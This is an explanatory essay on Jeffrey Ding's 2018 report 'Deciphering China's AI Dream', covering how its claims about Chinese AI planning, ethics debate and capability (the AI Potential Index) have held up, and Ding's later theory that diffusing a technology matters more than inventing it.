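# Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" (2018) and how its judgements have held up

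## What the 2018 report argued and who used it

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) examines China's plans to lead the world in artificial intelligence and its progress towards that goal. Ding wrote it as a graduate student at the University of Oxford, where he led research on China at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity. The report appeared in March 2018, when many in Washington and the press believed that China was overtaking the United States in AI, or soon would. Ding disputed that view and three other beliefs about how China plans, who decides there, and whether anyone there discusses the ethics and safety of AI.

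### The setting

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who later advised the Chinese government on AI called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, peaked for the year right after the match.

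The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan has three stages, each with a target for the AI industry's gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as to final users.

| By | Goal | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion | RMB 1 trillion |
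| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | RMB 400 billion | RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion | RMB 10 trillion |

The core industry makes chips, basic software and other things that any sector can use. The related industries make products like smart vehicles and robots. Ding called the line between the two fuzzy, but the targets were clearly ambitious. The research firm iiMedia expected the Chinese AI industry to produce about RMB 15 billion in 2017. If the State Council was working from a similar estimate, its first target, for 2020, meant a tenfold rise in three years. The 2030 target for the core industry was about US$150 billion.

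Americans read the plan as a challenge. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, urged Washington to respond with its own strategy. A month later Axios' *New paper* (2017) relayed the argument of Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese venture capitalist and former head of Google China, that data and determination had put China in a head-to-head race with the United States. Talk of an "AI arms race" spread through the press that year. Even a National Security Council memo about 5G telephone networks mentioned China winning the "algorithm battles".

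### How Ding worked

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa at the age of three. He worked at the US State Department and the Hong Kong Legislative Council before studying international relations at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. He reads Mandarin, and in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, he said that Western views of Chinese AI were flawed partly because few of the people who held them read Chinese sources.

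For the report, Ding translated Chinese texts, compiled figures on the AI industry from consultancies, trade agencies and market researchers, and talked to people who had consulted for Chinese companies and institutions. His most useful text was a book of about 500 pages on AI strategy, published in November 2017 by the research institute of the internet company Tencent and a research academy under China's industry ministry. The argument relies little on the conversations. Most of the claims are supported by a footnoted document or figure, though many of the footnotes cite English-language newspapers and consultants' reports rather than material Ding was the first to find.

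The report has four parts, which cover the context of China's AI strategy, the strategy's components, the country's AI capabilities and the strategy's likely consequences. Each part challenges one belief.

### The four beliefs

Earlier government measures count against the first claim, that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council plan. The city of Tianjin announced a US$5 billion AI fund a month before that plan. In 2016 a five-year plan for emerging industries ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and a separate three-year plan aimed to create an AI market worth hundreds of billions of renminbi. In February 2017 the government added AI to its list of "megaprojects", which receive substantial research funding.

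China had already used megaprojects: a 2006 science plan launched sixteen of them and made "indigenous innovation" a national aim. Ding also found the same sequence in biotechnology, where a modest programme in the 1980s led to a coordinating body, then a national policy and larger funds.

Chinese strategists also did not think they were leading. The Tencent book described China as following the United States and Canada in issuing a national AI strategy, and analysts had noticed similarities between the State Council plan and three reports that the Obama administration released starting in October 2016. As Ding told Wiblin and Harris, Western observers believed they had to catch up with China's plan, while Chinese writers believed China was behind. This is the best documented of his four corrections, since anyone can check the order of the plans.

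Ding described a contest between ministries, contrary to the belief that China's approach is top-down and monolithic. The three-year plan of 2016 had assigned the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator to advance the AI industry. The State Council plan put a new implementation office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three agencies. When the office opened four months later, it involved 15 government bodies, and the planning commission was named alongside the science ministry. The industry ministry issued its own action plan in December 2017.

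Some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers had helped draft the 2006 science plan, and during the drafting prominent Chinese scientists attacked it in a special issue of *Nature* for giving bureaucrats too much control over research. Companies also had their own interests. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were rich before the state took up AI, and they did not depend on state money as earlier "national champions" had.

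The evidence of rivalry over AI is weaker than the evidence of rivalry in 2006. It rests largely on which agencies a document leaves out, and on one American analyst's reading of that omission. Ding claimed only "some evidence" of infighting. He also reported considerable evidence that points towards central control: the state picked four companies to lead national AI platforms, more than 35 technology firms had set up Communist Party committees, and officials were discussing 1% stakes in the largest platforms, with board seats attached. He accepted that the central government had "an important guiding role", but rejected the picture of a single actor issuing orders.

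The belief that China was winning drew the most attention, and Ding's answer to it was a number. His AI Potential Index, a score from 0 to 100 for a country's share of the world's AI capabilities, gave China 17 and the United States 33. But he had other evidence, some of it more telling:

- Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits. None of the ten leading Chinese chip companies specialised in graphics processors, the chips best suited to training AI, while four of the ten leading American ones did.
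- Nearly half of AI researchers in the United States had more than ten years' experience, against a quarter in China.
- Of 79 purchases of AI companies between 2012 and July 2017, American firms made 66 and Chinese firms three.

Some figures favoured China. It had almost drawn level with the United States on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, with 159 machines to 168 in June 2017, though Ding doubted that such machines yet mattered much for AI. He also questioned the word "winning", because China might define it differently from the United States and the two industries were partly intertwined. A South African company, Naspers, owned a third of Tencent, and the number of American-backed investments in Chinese start-ups had risen from 5 to 20 in a year. He later objected to the phrase "arms race" on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), arguing that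 the Cold War rivals could count each other's missiles and that AI offers nothing comparable to count.

The last belief Ding disputed was that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. His main evidence was the Tencent book, in which one chapter goes through the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines from a 2017 conference in California, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. He added that Chinese researchers were helping to translate an international engineering body's report on ethical design. He also described a Beijing seminar in November 2017 at which the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry too much, while another legal scholar wanted to deal with the problems in advance. The State Council plan promised a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025 but gave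 no details of their contents.

Ding also presented the contrary evidence. Of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference, only one worked at a Chinese institution, Andrew Ng, then at Baidu. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at the same university in Hong Kong. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the letter, had funded 37 researchers to work on AI safety, none of them at a Chinese institution. These counts show how little Chinese researchers took part in Western discussions, but Ding's point was about what people were saying in Chinese, which the counts do not measure.

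Still, a book, a translation project and a seminar are enough to refute the claim of "little to no discussion", but they don't show much more. Ding strengthened the case in an April 2019 article, where he described a long essay on AI safety by Zhao Tingyang, an influential philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and an article by Zhou Zhihua, who runs a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University. Zhou argued that researchers should stay away from "strong AI" even if it proves possible. Ding also acknowledged that censorship kept some subjects out of the debate, such as the use of facial recognition against ethnic minorities.

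### What the report expected

Most of the report describes the present. Ding thought it too early for firm conclusions about the long run, and he made few statements about the future:

- Catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all".
- Data may become less important than the other drivers of AI development (hardware, research and the commercial sector), because future algorithms may need less ready-made data.
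- Speculative over-investment could lead to cycles of boom and bust in Chinese AI.
- AI "may be the first technology domain" in which China becomes the international standard-setter.

Ding had a concrete sign of the last of these. The main international standards bodies had just formed a committee on AI, chaired by a Huawei director, which was due to hold its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Every item on the list contains a "may" or a "could", and none has a date or a probability, so they are hard to refute and nobody can fairly hold him to a forecast of how long an American lead would last.

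### Who used it

The Centre for the Governance of AI's page for *Deciphering China's AI Dream* lists MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post among the outlets that covered the report. Some later coverage was more about Ding than the report. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), a profile in *Fortune*, presented him as correcting the conventional wisdom on China, but drew on his newsletter and testimony and never mentioned the report.

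The clearest case of the work reaching policymakers is Ding's testimony on June 7, 2019 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China. The commission asked him to assess China's national AI capabilities, the same question he had tried to answer with the index. He reused some of the index's figures in a new framework and concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States. The invitation shows that Ding had standing as an expert, but it is weak evidence that anyone changed a policy.

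Two long interviews drew directly on the report. Lucas Perry, who hosted the Future of Life Institute podcast in August 2019, took Ding through its four parts in order and repeated the index scores. He overstated the gap, however, by saying that China was about half as capable as the United States on every dimension, when Ding had put China ahead on data. The second interview was for 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers with social impact. Wiblin and Harris built their introduction around the four beliefs and added a talk from October 2019 in which Ding went back over what he had got wrong, including the index. Both organisations shared the Future of Humanity Institute's concern about long-term risks from AI.

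Praise for the report is easier to find than evidence of its use. In an interview for the consultancy McKinsey, Michael Chui called it "a bit of a seminal paper" that had busted some myths. The Future of Humanity Institute's earlier announcement included Ding's hope that the report would serve as a "foundational document". Neither remark shows who relied on it or for what.

### ChinAI and the end of the institute

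Ding carried on the report's method in ChinAI, a newsletter in which he translates Chinese writing on AI by scholars, journalists, companies and officials, usually with a short commentary. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) counted 48 issues by April 2019. That month, MIT Technology Review published five lessons he had drawn from the work. In one, which explains why the newsletter exists, Ding wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse major Western AI news within a day or two, but very little is translated in the other direction.

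Some of the translations cast more doubt on China's AI strength than anything in the report. One essay, by the investment writer Li Guofei, drew on interviews with Tencent insiders and found that the company's algorithms still profiled its users imprecisely, because departments treated customer data as their "private property". This weakens the case that China has an advantage because it has so many internet users. But Ding also wrote about a less reassuring subject, the part that two facial-recognition companies, SenseTime and Megvii, played in the surveillance of Xinjiang.

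ChinAI passed its 300th issue by 2025, and reading lists on Chinese AI policy include its archive for newcomers. It has continued since the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding started it, closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already left Oxford in 2021 and become an independent non-profit.

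## How the AI Potential Index put China at half the US level

Ding calculated the scores of 17 for China and 33 for the United States from eight proxy measures, which stand in for things nobody can count directly. He used measures he could find for both countries, grouped them under the four drivers of AI development, and expressed each as a share of the world total.

### The arithmetic

| Driver | Proxy measure | Year | China | United States |
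|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production | 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Financing of FPGA makers | 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | *Average* | | *5.8* | *46.2* |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | not stated | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference | 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| | *Average* | | *16.8* | *37.3* |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies | 2017 | 23% | 42% |
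| | Investment in AI companies | 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI start-ups | 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | *Average* | | *25.9* | *41.1* |

FPGAs are chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after the chip is made, which helps in a field where the software changes quickly. AAAI is one of the leading AI research conferences.

Ding averaged the measures within each driver and then averaged the four drivers, giving each the same weight:

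China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

China scored 17.1 and the United States 32.5, which put China at 53% of the American level. Because Ding averaged in two steps, the proxies have unequal weights. The number of phone users is the only proxy in its driver and makes up a quarter of the index, while each hardware or research measure makes up an eighth and each commercial measure a twelfth. Phone users account for 5 of China's 17 points, and a single year of start-up funding accounts for another 4.

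A score of 100 would mean that one country had complete control of AI technology. The index measures a country's average share of some inputs to AI, mostly between 2012 and 2017. Ding suggested that scores for past years could help to project trends, but he didn't calculate any, so the index is not a forecast. It also doesn't include any measure of how well AI programs perform. A score half as high therefore doesn't mean that Chinese systems worked half as well, or that China was some number of years behind.

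### Does data outweigh everything else?

China led in data, and some well-placed people thought data mattered most. Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive who was then Baidu's chief operating officer, made this argument in November 2017 on a podcast by the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017). He said a company could hire a million great engineers and still fail to build a system that understands conversation, because such systems have to learn from data. He expected data to become a primary means of production in the age of AI, as land had been in farming economies. Lu thought China had a "structural advantage" because companies there could collect and use data more easily, though he limited this to "certain segments, not on everything". He also thought China was unlikely to produce research like DeepMind's or OpenAI's within the next few years.

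Kai-Fu Lee and Paul Triolo went further that December in Eurasia Group's *AI in China Cutting Through the Hype*. They argued that each Chinese user produces far more data, so counting users misses most of China's advantage. China had three times as many mobile phone users as the United States but fifty times the volume of mobile payments, according to their figures as relayed by GZERO Media (2017). The ratio for shared bicycles was 300 to one, according to Axios. Lee and Triolo expected a very good scientist with a lot of data to beat a brilliant one with little, and called China's lead in data "insurmountable".

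Ding tested how much more data would have to matter for China to draw level. Suppose that data has *w* times the weight of each other driver. The other three drivers add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the scores are equal when

20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

*w* = (124.6 − 48.5) / (20 − 5.5) = 5.25

To find how important data would have to be for China to match the US, Ding multiplied the data driver by a factor *x* and divided the other three by the same factor. The two countries' scores were equal at *x* ≈ 2.29. Because he had raised data and lowered the others by a factor of more than two, he reported that data would need "over four times" the importance of each other driver. The exact figure is *x* squared, or 5.25, so he slightly understated the importance data would need. Data would then make up 64% of the index.

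That is a demanding assumption, but the test can't rule it out. Ding noted that surveyed AI experts disagreed widely about how much each input contributes to progress. The calculation shows what Lu's supporters have to assume, and it is up to them to justify it.

Ding's test is a weaker answer to Lee and Triolo because, as he said, it assumed that the proxies were fairly accurate, and Lee and Triolo dispute that. Even with equal weights, China would match the American score if it had about 82% of the world's data and the American share stayed at 5.5%. A count of phones could not give China a share that large, but a count of mobile payments might, if few people outside the two countries used them.

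But mobile payments are a poor measure of all data, because Americans mostly pay by card, and card payments leave records too. The best check comes from Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), who used eight indicators of data in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a comparison of China, the European Union and the United States for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. China was far ahead in people using mobile payments, 525 million to 55 million, and also in broadband subscriptions and data from internet-connected devices. The United States led in what they call productivity data, and in health records, mapping and genetic data. China scored 11.6 points for data and the United States 8.1, a lead of 1.4 to one. This broader measure therefore gave China a smaller lead than the 3.6 to one from Ding's phone figures, even though 2.5 of China's points were for having the fewest regulatory barriers,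 which doesn't measure the quantity of data.

Ding had other reasons for caution. A 2017 cybersecurity law stopped foreign firms from storing data on Chinese customers abroad. This kept the data under Chinese control but discouraged companies from pooling it across borders, which could put China at a disadvantage if other countries shared theirs. China's lax privacy rules also might not last. In January 2018 the government issued a standard on personal information that one American analyst judged stricter than the European Union's data protection regulation.

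### How much the result depends on Ding's choices

Ding published only one version of the index. The results below, which are not in his report, come from rerunning his arithmetic with one change at a time. The third change uses investment shares of 33.2% for China and 51.1% for the United States, from the start-up database IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute. Ding cited these shares but left them out of the index.

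| Version | China | United States | China as a fraction of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's index | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Without data | 16.2 | 41.5 | 0.39 |
| Without 2017 start-up funding | 14.4 | 32.9 | 0.44 |
| With IT Juzi and Tencent investment shares | 19.3 | 33.2 | 0.58 |
| With supercomputers added to hardware | 19.3 | 31.5 | 0.61 |

Combining the two changes that hurt China lowers the fraction to 0.30, and combining the two that help it raises the fraction to 0.67. The United States is ahead in every case. "About half" is a reasonable middle value, but someone using the same sources and making slightly different choices could have published "a third" or "two-thirds".

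The weakest proxy is the number of phone users, which Ding used as a substitute for data because he had found estimates of China's share of the world's data (20% by 2020 and 30% by 2030) but no comparable American figures. The entries appear to count subscriptions rather than people, since the American total of 416.7 million is larger than the country's population. The two countries' shares also imply different world totals, 7.0 billion for China and 7.6 billion for the US. Using the larger total for both would cut China's share to about 18.5%, though its score would still round to 17.

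Among the hardware figures, semiconductor production covers all kinds of chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Ding's reason for using it was that ordinary chipmakers were adapting their processors for AI and buying start-ups that designed AI chips. The FPGA figure is more relevant to AI, but it covers only four companies, two in each country, and the source did not specify the period. Ding doubted that supercomputers were relevant and left them out. This was defensible and, as the table shows, had a considerable effect on the result.

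Ding warned that the 2015 conference figures used to measure research might be out of date. They probably favoured the United States, whose share of AAAI presentations had fallen from 55.2% in 2010 to 48.4% in 2015 while China's rose from 12.1% to 20.5%. The count of experts also depends on who is defined as an expert. The Tencent figures covered employees of AI companies, while other studies counted people with relevant profiles on job sites or people who had written conference papers.

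The start-up funding measure, by contrast, overstated China's position. China's share of global AI start-up funding rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, the year Ding used. Castro and colleagues found that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than American ones in 2017, but not in 2016 or 2018. The index gave that one year as much weight as the previous five years of investment. The figures for those earlier years are also uncertain. One source put investment in Chinese AI companies at $2.6 billion, while IT Juzi and Tencent put it at $9.6 billion over a period they did not make clear.

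Ding was open about most of this. He called the index a "first-cut" and a "rough-guess measure", said that equal weights were only for the first version, and conceded that nobody could quantify the quality of data or the presence of exceptional researchers. He also wrote that the specific numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. But changing a single input moves China's score relative to the US between 0.39 and 0.61, so that caveat doesn't go far enough. Better data would not settle how to weight the inputs, either. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, asked which advantages in AI matter most strategically and found no easy answer.

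### A later index

Castro and colleagues chose their weights openly, dividing 100 points among 30 metrics in six categories according to how important they thought each metric was. They then split each metric's points among the three regions, usually in proportion to the regions' figures. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2019, against 116 in the United States and 92 in the European Union, so it received about half of the two points available. Where they lacked good numbers, they ranked the regions and scored the ranks.

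The United States scored 44.2, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. These are shares of a three-region total, so the US figure isn't directly comparable with Ding's 33, which is a share of the world total. The ratio of China's score to the US score is comparable, and it was 0.73, well above Ding's 0.53.

Most of the difference comes from two categories, data and the adoption of AI by firms, which together carried 35 of the 100 points. China led in both. Without them, China's score falls to 0.37 of the US score, close to the 0.39 in Ding's index without data. The two indices therefore give roughly similar results for chips, research, talent and companies. They differ on how much China's data and use of AI should count, and neither index provides a way to determine that.

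When Castro and colleagues adjusted for the number of workers, the American score rose to 58.2 and China's fell to 17.5, behind the European Union's 24.3. The unadjusted scores are a better measure of national power, which was Ding's subject, but the adjusted ones show how much China's position in 2019 depended on its large population.

A second *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) updated 15 of the metrics and added one. China had gained on the United States, or extended a lead, in more than half of the updated metrics. Yet the overall gap widened slightly, to 44.6 for the United States against 32.0 for China, because the United States did very well on heavily weighted measures like venture funding. In 2019 Chinese AI firms raised about 40% as much as American ones, down from 80% over the previous two years.

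### The case that China was overtaking

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, looked at similar indicators and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (2020), an essay on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, they called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security uses of AI. They expected it to overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade unless Washington mounted a national effort.

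They pointed out that WeChat Pay, Tencent's payment service, had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in an international facial recognition contest in 2018. China was graduating 185,000 computer scientists a year and the United States 65,000. They also cited a projection by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that China would lead in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2020 and the most-cited 1% by 2025. The projection partly answers Ding's objection, in his interview with Vanian, that China's many papers and patents attracted fewer citations from abroad than American ones.

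Some of Allison and Schmidt's evidence is weaker than it looks. They wrote that Chinese start-ups received five of every ten venture capital dollars invested in AI in 2018 and American firms four. Castro and colleagues put American firms ahead that year, and the five-to-four split closely resembles the 48% and 38% that Ding reported for 2017. Allison and Schmidt also repeated one investor's estimate that Chinese facial recognition firms had a million times more images than their American counterparts. That estimate compares only companies. Vanian reported Ding's point that the FBI's database had over 640 million faces, compared with more than a billion in China's. Most of Allison and Schmidt's examples are fields where China was strong, such as payments, drones and 5G equipment, and they did not weigh these against fields where it was weak.

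They did name some of the weak ones. They expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade, and said that half of the world's AI "superstars" worked for American companies. They also expected the United States to have the advantage if the following decade brought more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. If the decade was mainly spent applying existing methods, they expected China to have it, because they thought the quantity of good data would decide the matter. Ding's index does not measure adoption, so it cannot test that second possibility.

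## Ding's later view: spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Allison and Schmidt expected China to have the advantage if countries spent the 2020s mainly applying existing AI. Ding came to agree that application would matter most, but he expected it to favour the United States. He first worked out his reasons in his Oxford doctoral thesis (Ding 2021) and developed them in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which won a prize for the year's best book in international relations. He argues that a country gains power from a new technology by spreading it through the whole economy, even if someone else invented it.

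### How a technology shifts power

Ding starts with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, are useful in most industries, and need further inventions in those industries before they pay off. He recounts in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that electricity raised productivity once engineers had improved power generation, factory owners had reorganised their plants and manufacturers had designed appliances like washing machines. In the rival theory, the leading-sector view, a country becomes powerful by making the main breakthroughs in a new, fast-growing industry and earning monopoly profits from it.

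The two theories therefore call for different kinds of people. On Ding's theory, a country needs many competent engineers to adapt a general-purpose technology to each of its uses. Ding calls the schools, training and professional links that produce them "skill infrastructure". In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he gave community colleges and skill certification programmes as examples for AI. On the leading-sector view, a country needs outstanding experts, heavy research spending and ways to stop its inventions from leaking abroad.

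They also differ on timing. An industry earns monopoly profits early, before rivals can copy its inventions. A general-purpose technology takes decades to spread, which gives other countries time to learn about it, so being first matters less. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, where the gains from computers only showed up in the 1990s.

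In the last step, productivity rises in many industries at once, whereas the leading-sector view expects growth to come from a few. A country that sustains faster productivity growth than its rivals eventually overtakes them.

In testimony to Congress's US-China commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), Ding said that innovation capacity and diffusion capacity often go together, because the pioneer has a head start in using what it invents. But a country can be strong in one and weak in the other, because knowledge crosses borders. He cited an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

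### Three industrial revolutions

The book tests the two theories on three periods, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues summarise in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*.

**Britain in the first industrial revolution.** Ding credits Britain's rise to the spread of machinery across many trades, rather than to its dominance of any one industry. Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes taught engineering in evening lectures.

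During the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, Germany had the leading chemists and a celebrated chemical industry. But American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost every branch of industry, and the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy.

In the 1980s, during the third industrial revolution, many American policymakers feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power, as Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book. But computers spread further and faster through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

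The Japanese case is the most useful of the three because, on the leading-sector view, Japan should have taken the lead, and it never did. That outcome alone doesn't prove Ding right, because a shortfall in invention could also explain it. Ding reports that two other Oxford scholars, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, blame Japan's failure on its inability to produce radical breakthroughs in computing. To support his own explanation, Ding has to show that computers spread less in Japan and that this held back its productivity.

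In one chapter, Ding looks beyond the great powers and uses statistics from a wider range of countries to examine how training in software engineering relates to computerisation. Drezner thinks the book's quantitative evidence supports the theory. But this test covers only the link between skills and adoption. The claim that adoption then changes which country is strongest rests on the three histories.

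### China's diffusion deficit

Ding applied the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing new technology than at using it. Analysts who look only at such a country's inventions will overrate the country. Ding's historical example is the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

He measured the deficit using the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted the indicators into an innovation group, which included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and a diffusion group, which included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. The first two rows below show these averages,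 and the other rows show further evidence from his testimony and essays.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank for innovation capacity, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank for diffusion capacity, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 report | 83 | 16 |
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing, 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
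| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

China was close to the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. Ding acknowledged that China had spread some technologies very widely, including mobile payments and high-speed rail. He regarded these as exceptions, because Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. According to a 2020 report he cited, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations.

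Ding paid special attention to cloud computing, since many firms will get AI through it. The Chinese government subsidised it, but its rules on storing data within China and its internet censorship cut small businesses off from foreign services. Large state-owned companies worried about security and hesitated to move their data to the cloud.

Another obstacle was a shortage of skills, with China's labour ministry estimating that the country needed five million more people trained in AI. Ding objected to the graduate numbers that Allison and Schmidt cited because even hundreds of thousands of computer science graduates do not meet that need if their training is poor. The university count in the table is his attempt to allow for quality. Universities quickly offered a new AI degree after the education ministry approved it in 2018, but many lacked the computers and data to give students practical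 experience.

Ding's 2018 index counted inputs and AI firms. In his later work, he looks at how many businesses use a technology and whether the country has the skills and links to spread it. More conference papers from Chinese laboratories would have raised China's score on the index, but under the later approach they widen its diffusion deficit unless adoption rises too.

The evidence for the deficit has weaknesses. Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group, and a difference in rank doesn't show how far apart two countries are. The United States also ranked 15 places lower for diffusion than for innovation, compared with 33 places for China, so part of China's gap may come from the choice of indicators. The university count measures research and leaves out how many students each university trains.

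Most of the figures also describe older digital technologies, which may be a poor guide to AI. Castro and colleagues ranked Chinese firms ahead of American ones in adopting AI itself in 2019. Ding has good evidence that Chinese businesses were behind in cloud computing and other digital tools in the late 2010s, but his conclusion that they would also be slow to adopt AI is a prediction.

Ding still drew practical advice from this view in his 2023 testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He urged the United States to stay calm about China, support AI training at community colleges, and pay for centres that help small businesses adopt AI. He complained that the US government usually responded to any strategic technology by spending more on research.

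### The reviewers' objections

The reviewers in *Asia Policy* mostly admired the book, and Ding replied to them in the same issue. Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, agreed that earlier scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he thought the theory worked only in hindsight. If nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, a government cannot know which skills to invest in. Green technology, for example, might spread further than AI and would probably need different institutions.

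Ding replied that researchers can identify such technologies early, though not perfectly. One method counts the technical fields covered by patents that mention a technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* he had also cited a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. Hindsight is therefore a smaller problem for AI than for most new technologies.

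Wei and Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, raised a related problem about skills. They wanted Ding to specify beforehand which institutions work, since it is circular to call a country's training effective just because the technology spread there. Ding conceded that he had not done so. He said the institutions had changed over time, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, and shared only the function of giving more people the engineering knowledge a technology requires. Knowing that function doesn't help anyone choose between two education systems today. His count of universities is more useful here because it is made in advance and events could prove it wrong.

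According to Drezner, the book largely leaves out politics. Diffusion creates losers as well as winners, and its benefits may arrive decades after a government has paid for them. Wei and Solingen added that governments sometimes block a technology, and said the Trump administration and Congress were doing this with renewable energy. Ding agreed that these questions needed more research. He suggested that diffusion policies are politically difficult because their benefits are spread over many groups, while help for a leading sector goes to a few obvious winners. He named the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, as an example of long-term investment. He also thought his findings could at least warn leaders against mistakes, such as keeping out Chinese students who would add to America's AI workforce.

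Kang, of the University of Southern California, questioned the comparison with Japan. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per head to match the American economy. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match it with a quarter of the income per head. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He said Japan's income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output reached 71%, whereas China's output is now around 65%. On his measure, China has further to go than Japan did.

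Those two figures for Japan are inconsistent. Ding put Japan's population at about half that of the United States, and a country with half the people and 85% of the income per head would have an economy about 43% as large. The 71% was presumably calculated at market exchange rates, when the yen was strong, and the 85% after adjusting for prices. If both are adjusted for prices, Japan's economy was much further behind than Ding's reply suggests, which supports Kang's argument.

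Kang also cited Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to greater efficiency rather than more workers or capital. This suggests that China could keep catching up. Ding did not respond to this point in the roundtable, but *China's AI Implementation Gap* contains a partial answer. China's productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. It also slowed in many other countries, so the drop alone is not evidence of a specifically Chinese problem with diffusion.

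Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asked who decides what counts as successful adoption. Large technical systems often look more complete from a distance than they are, and the people in charge tend to overstate how well they work. Ding mentioned the question but did not answer it. Anyone comparing AI use in China and the United States has to address this question, because a firm that has tried a chatbot once and a firm that has reorganised its work around AI can both report using it.

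### Weeks or decades

Wei and Solingen also wondered whether AI might be an exception to the theory, because it replaces workers quickly and might drive its own spread. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, expects very rapid change. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, predicts that "transformative" AI will have arrived by 2028 and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center".

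The paper's claim about speed concerns military uses. Anthropic argues that once a new model can find software vulnerabilities or coordinate swarms of drones, the government that controls it can deploy that ability "in weeks, not years". On the wider economy, the paper sets out two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its controls on advanced chips and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does not tighten them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government then pushes companies and public bodies to adopt AI so effectively that China gains more from its slightly weaker models than the United States does from its own. Anthropic warns that China could lead in using AI, but does not say that it leads now.

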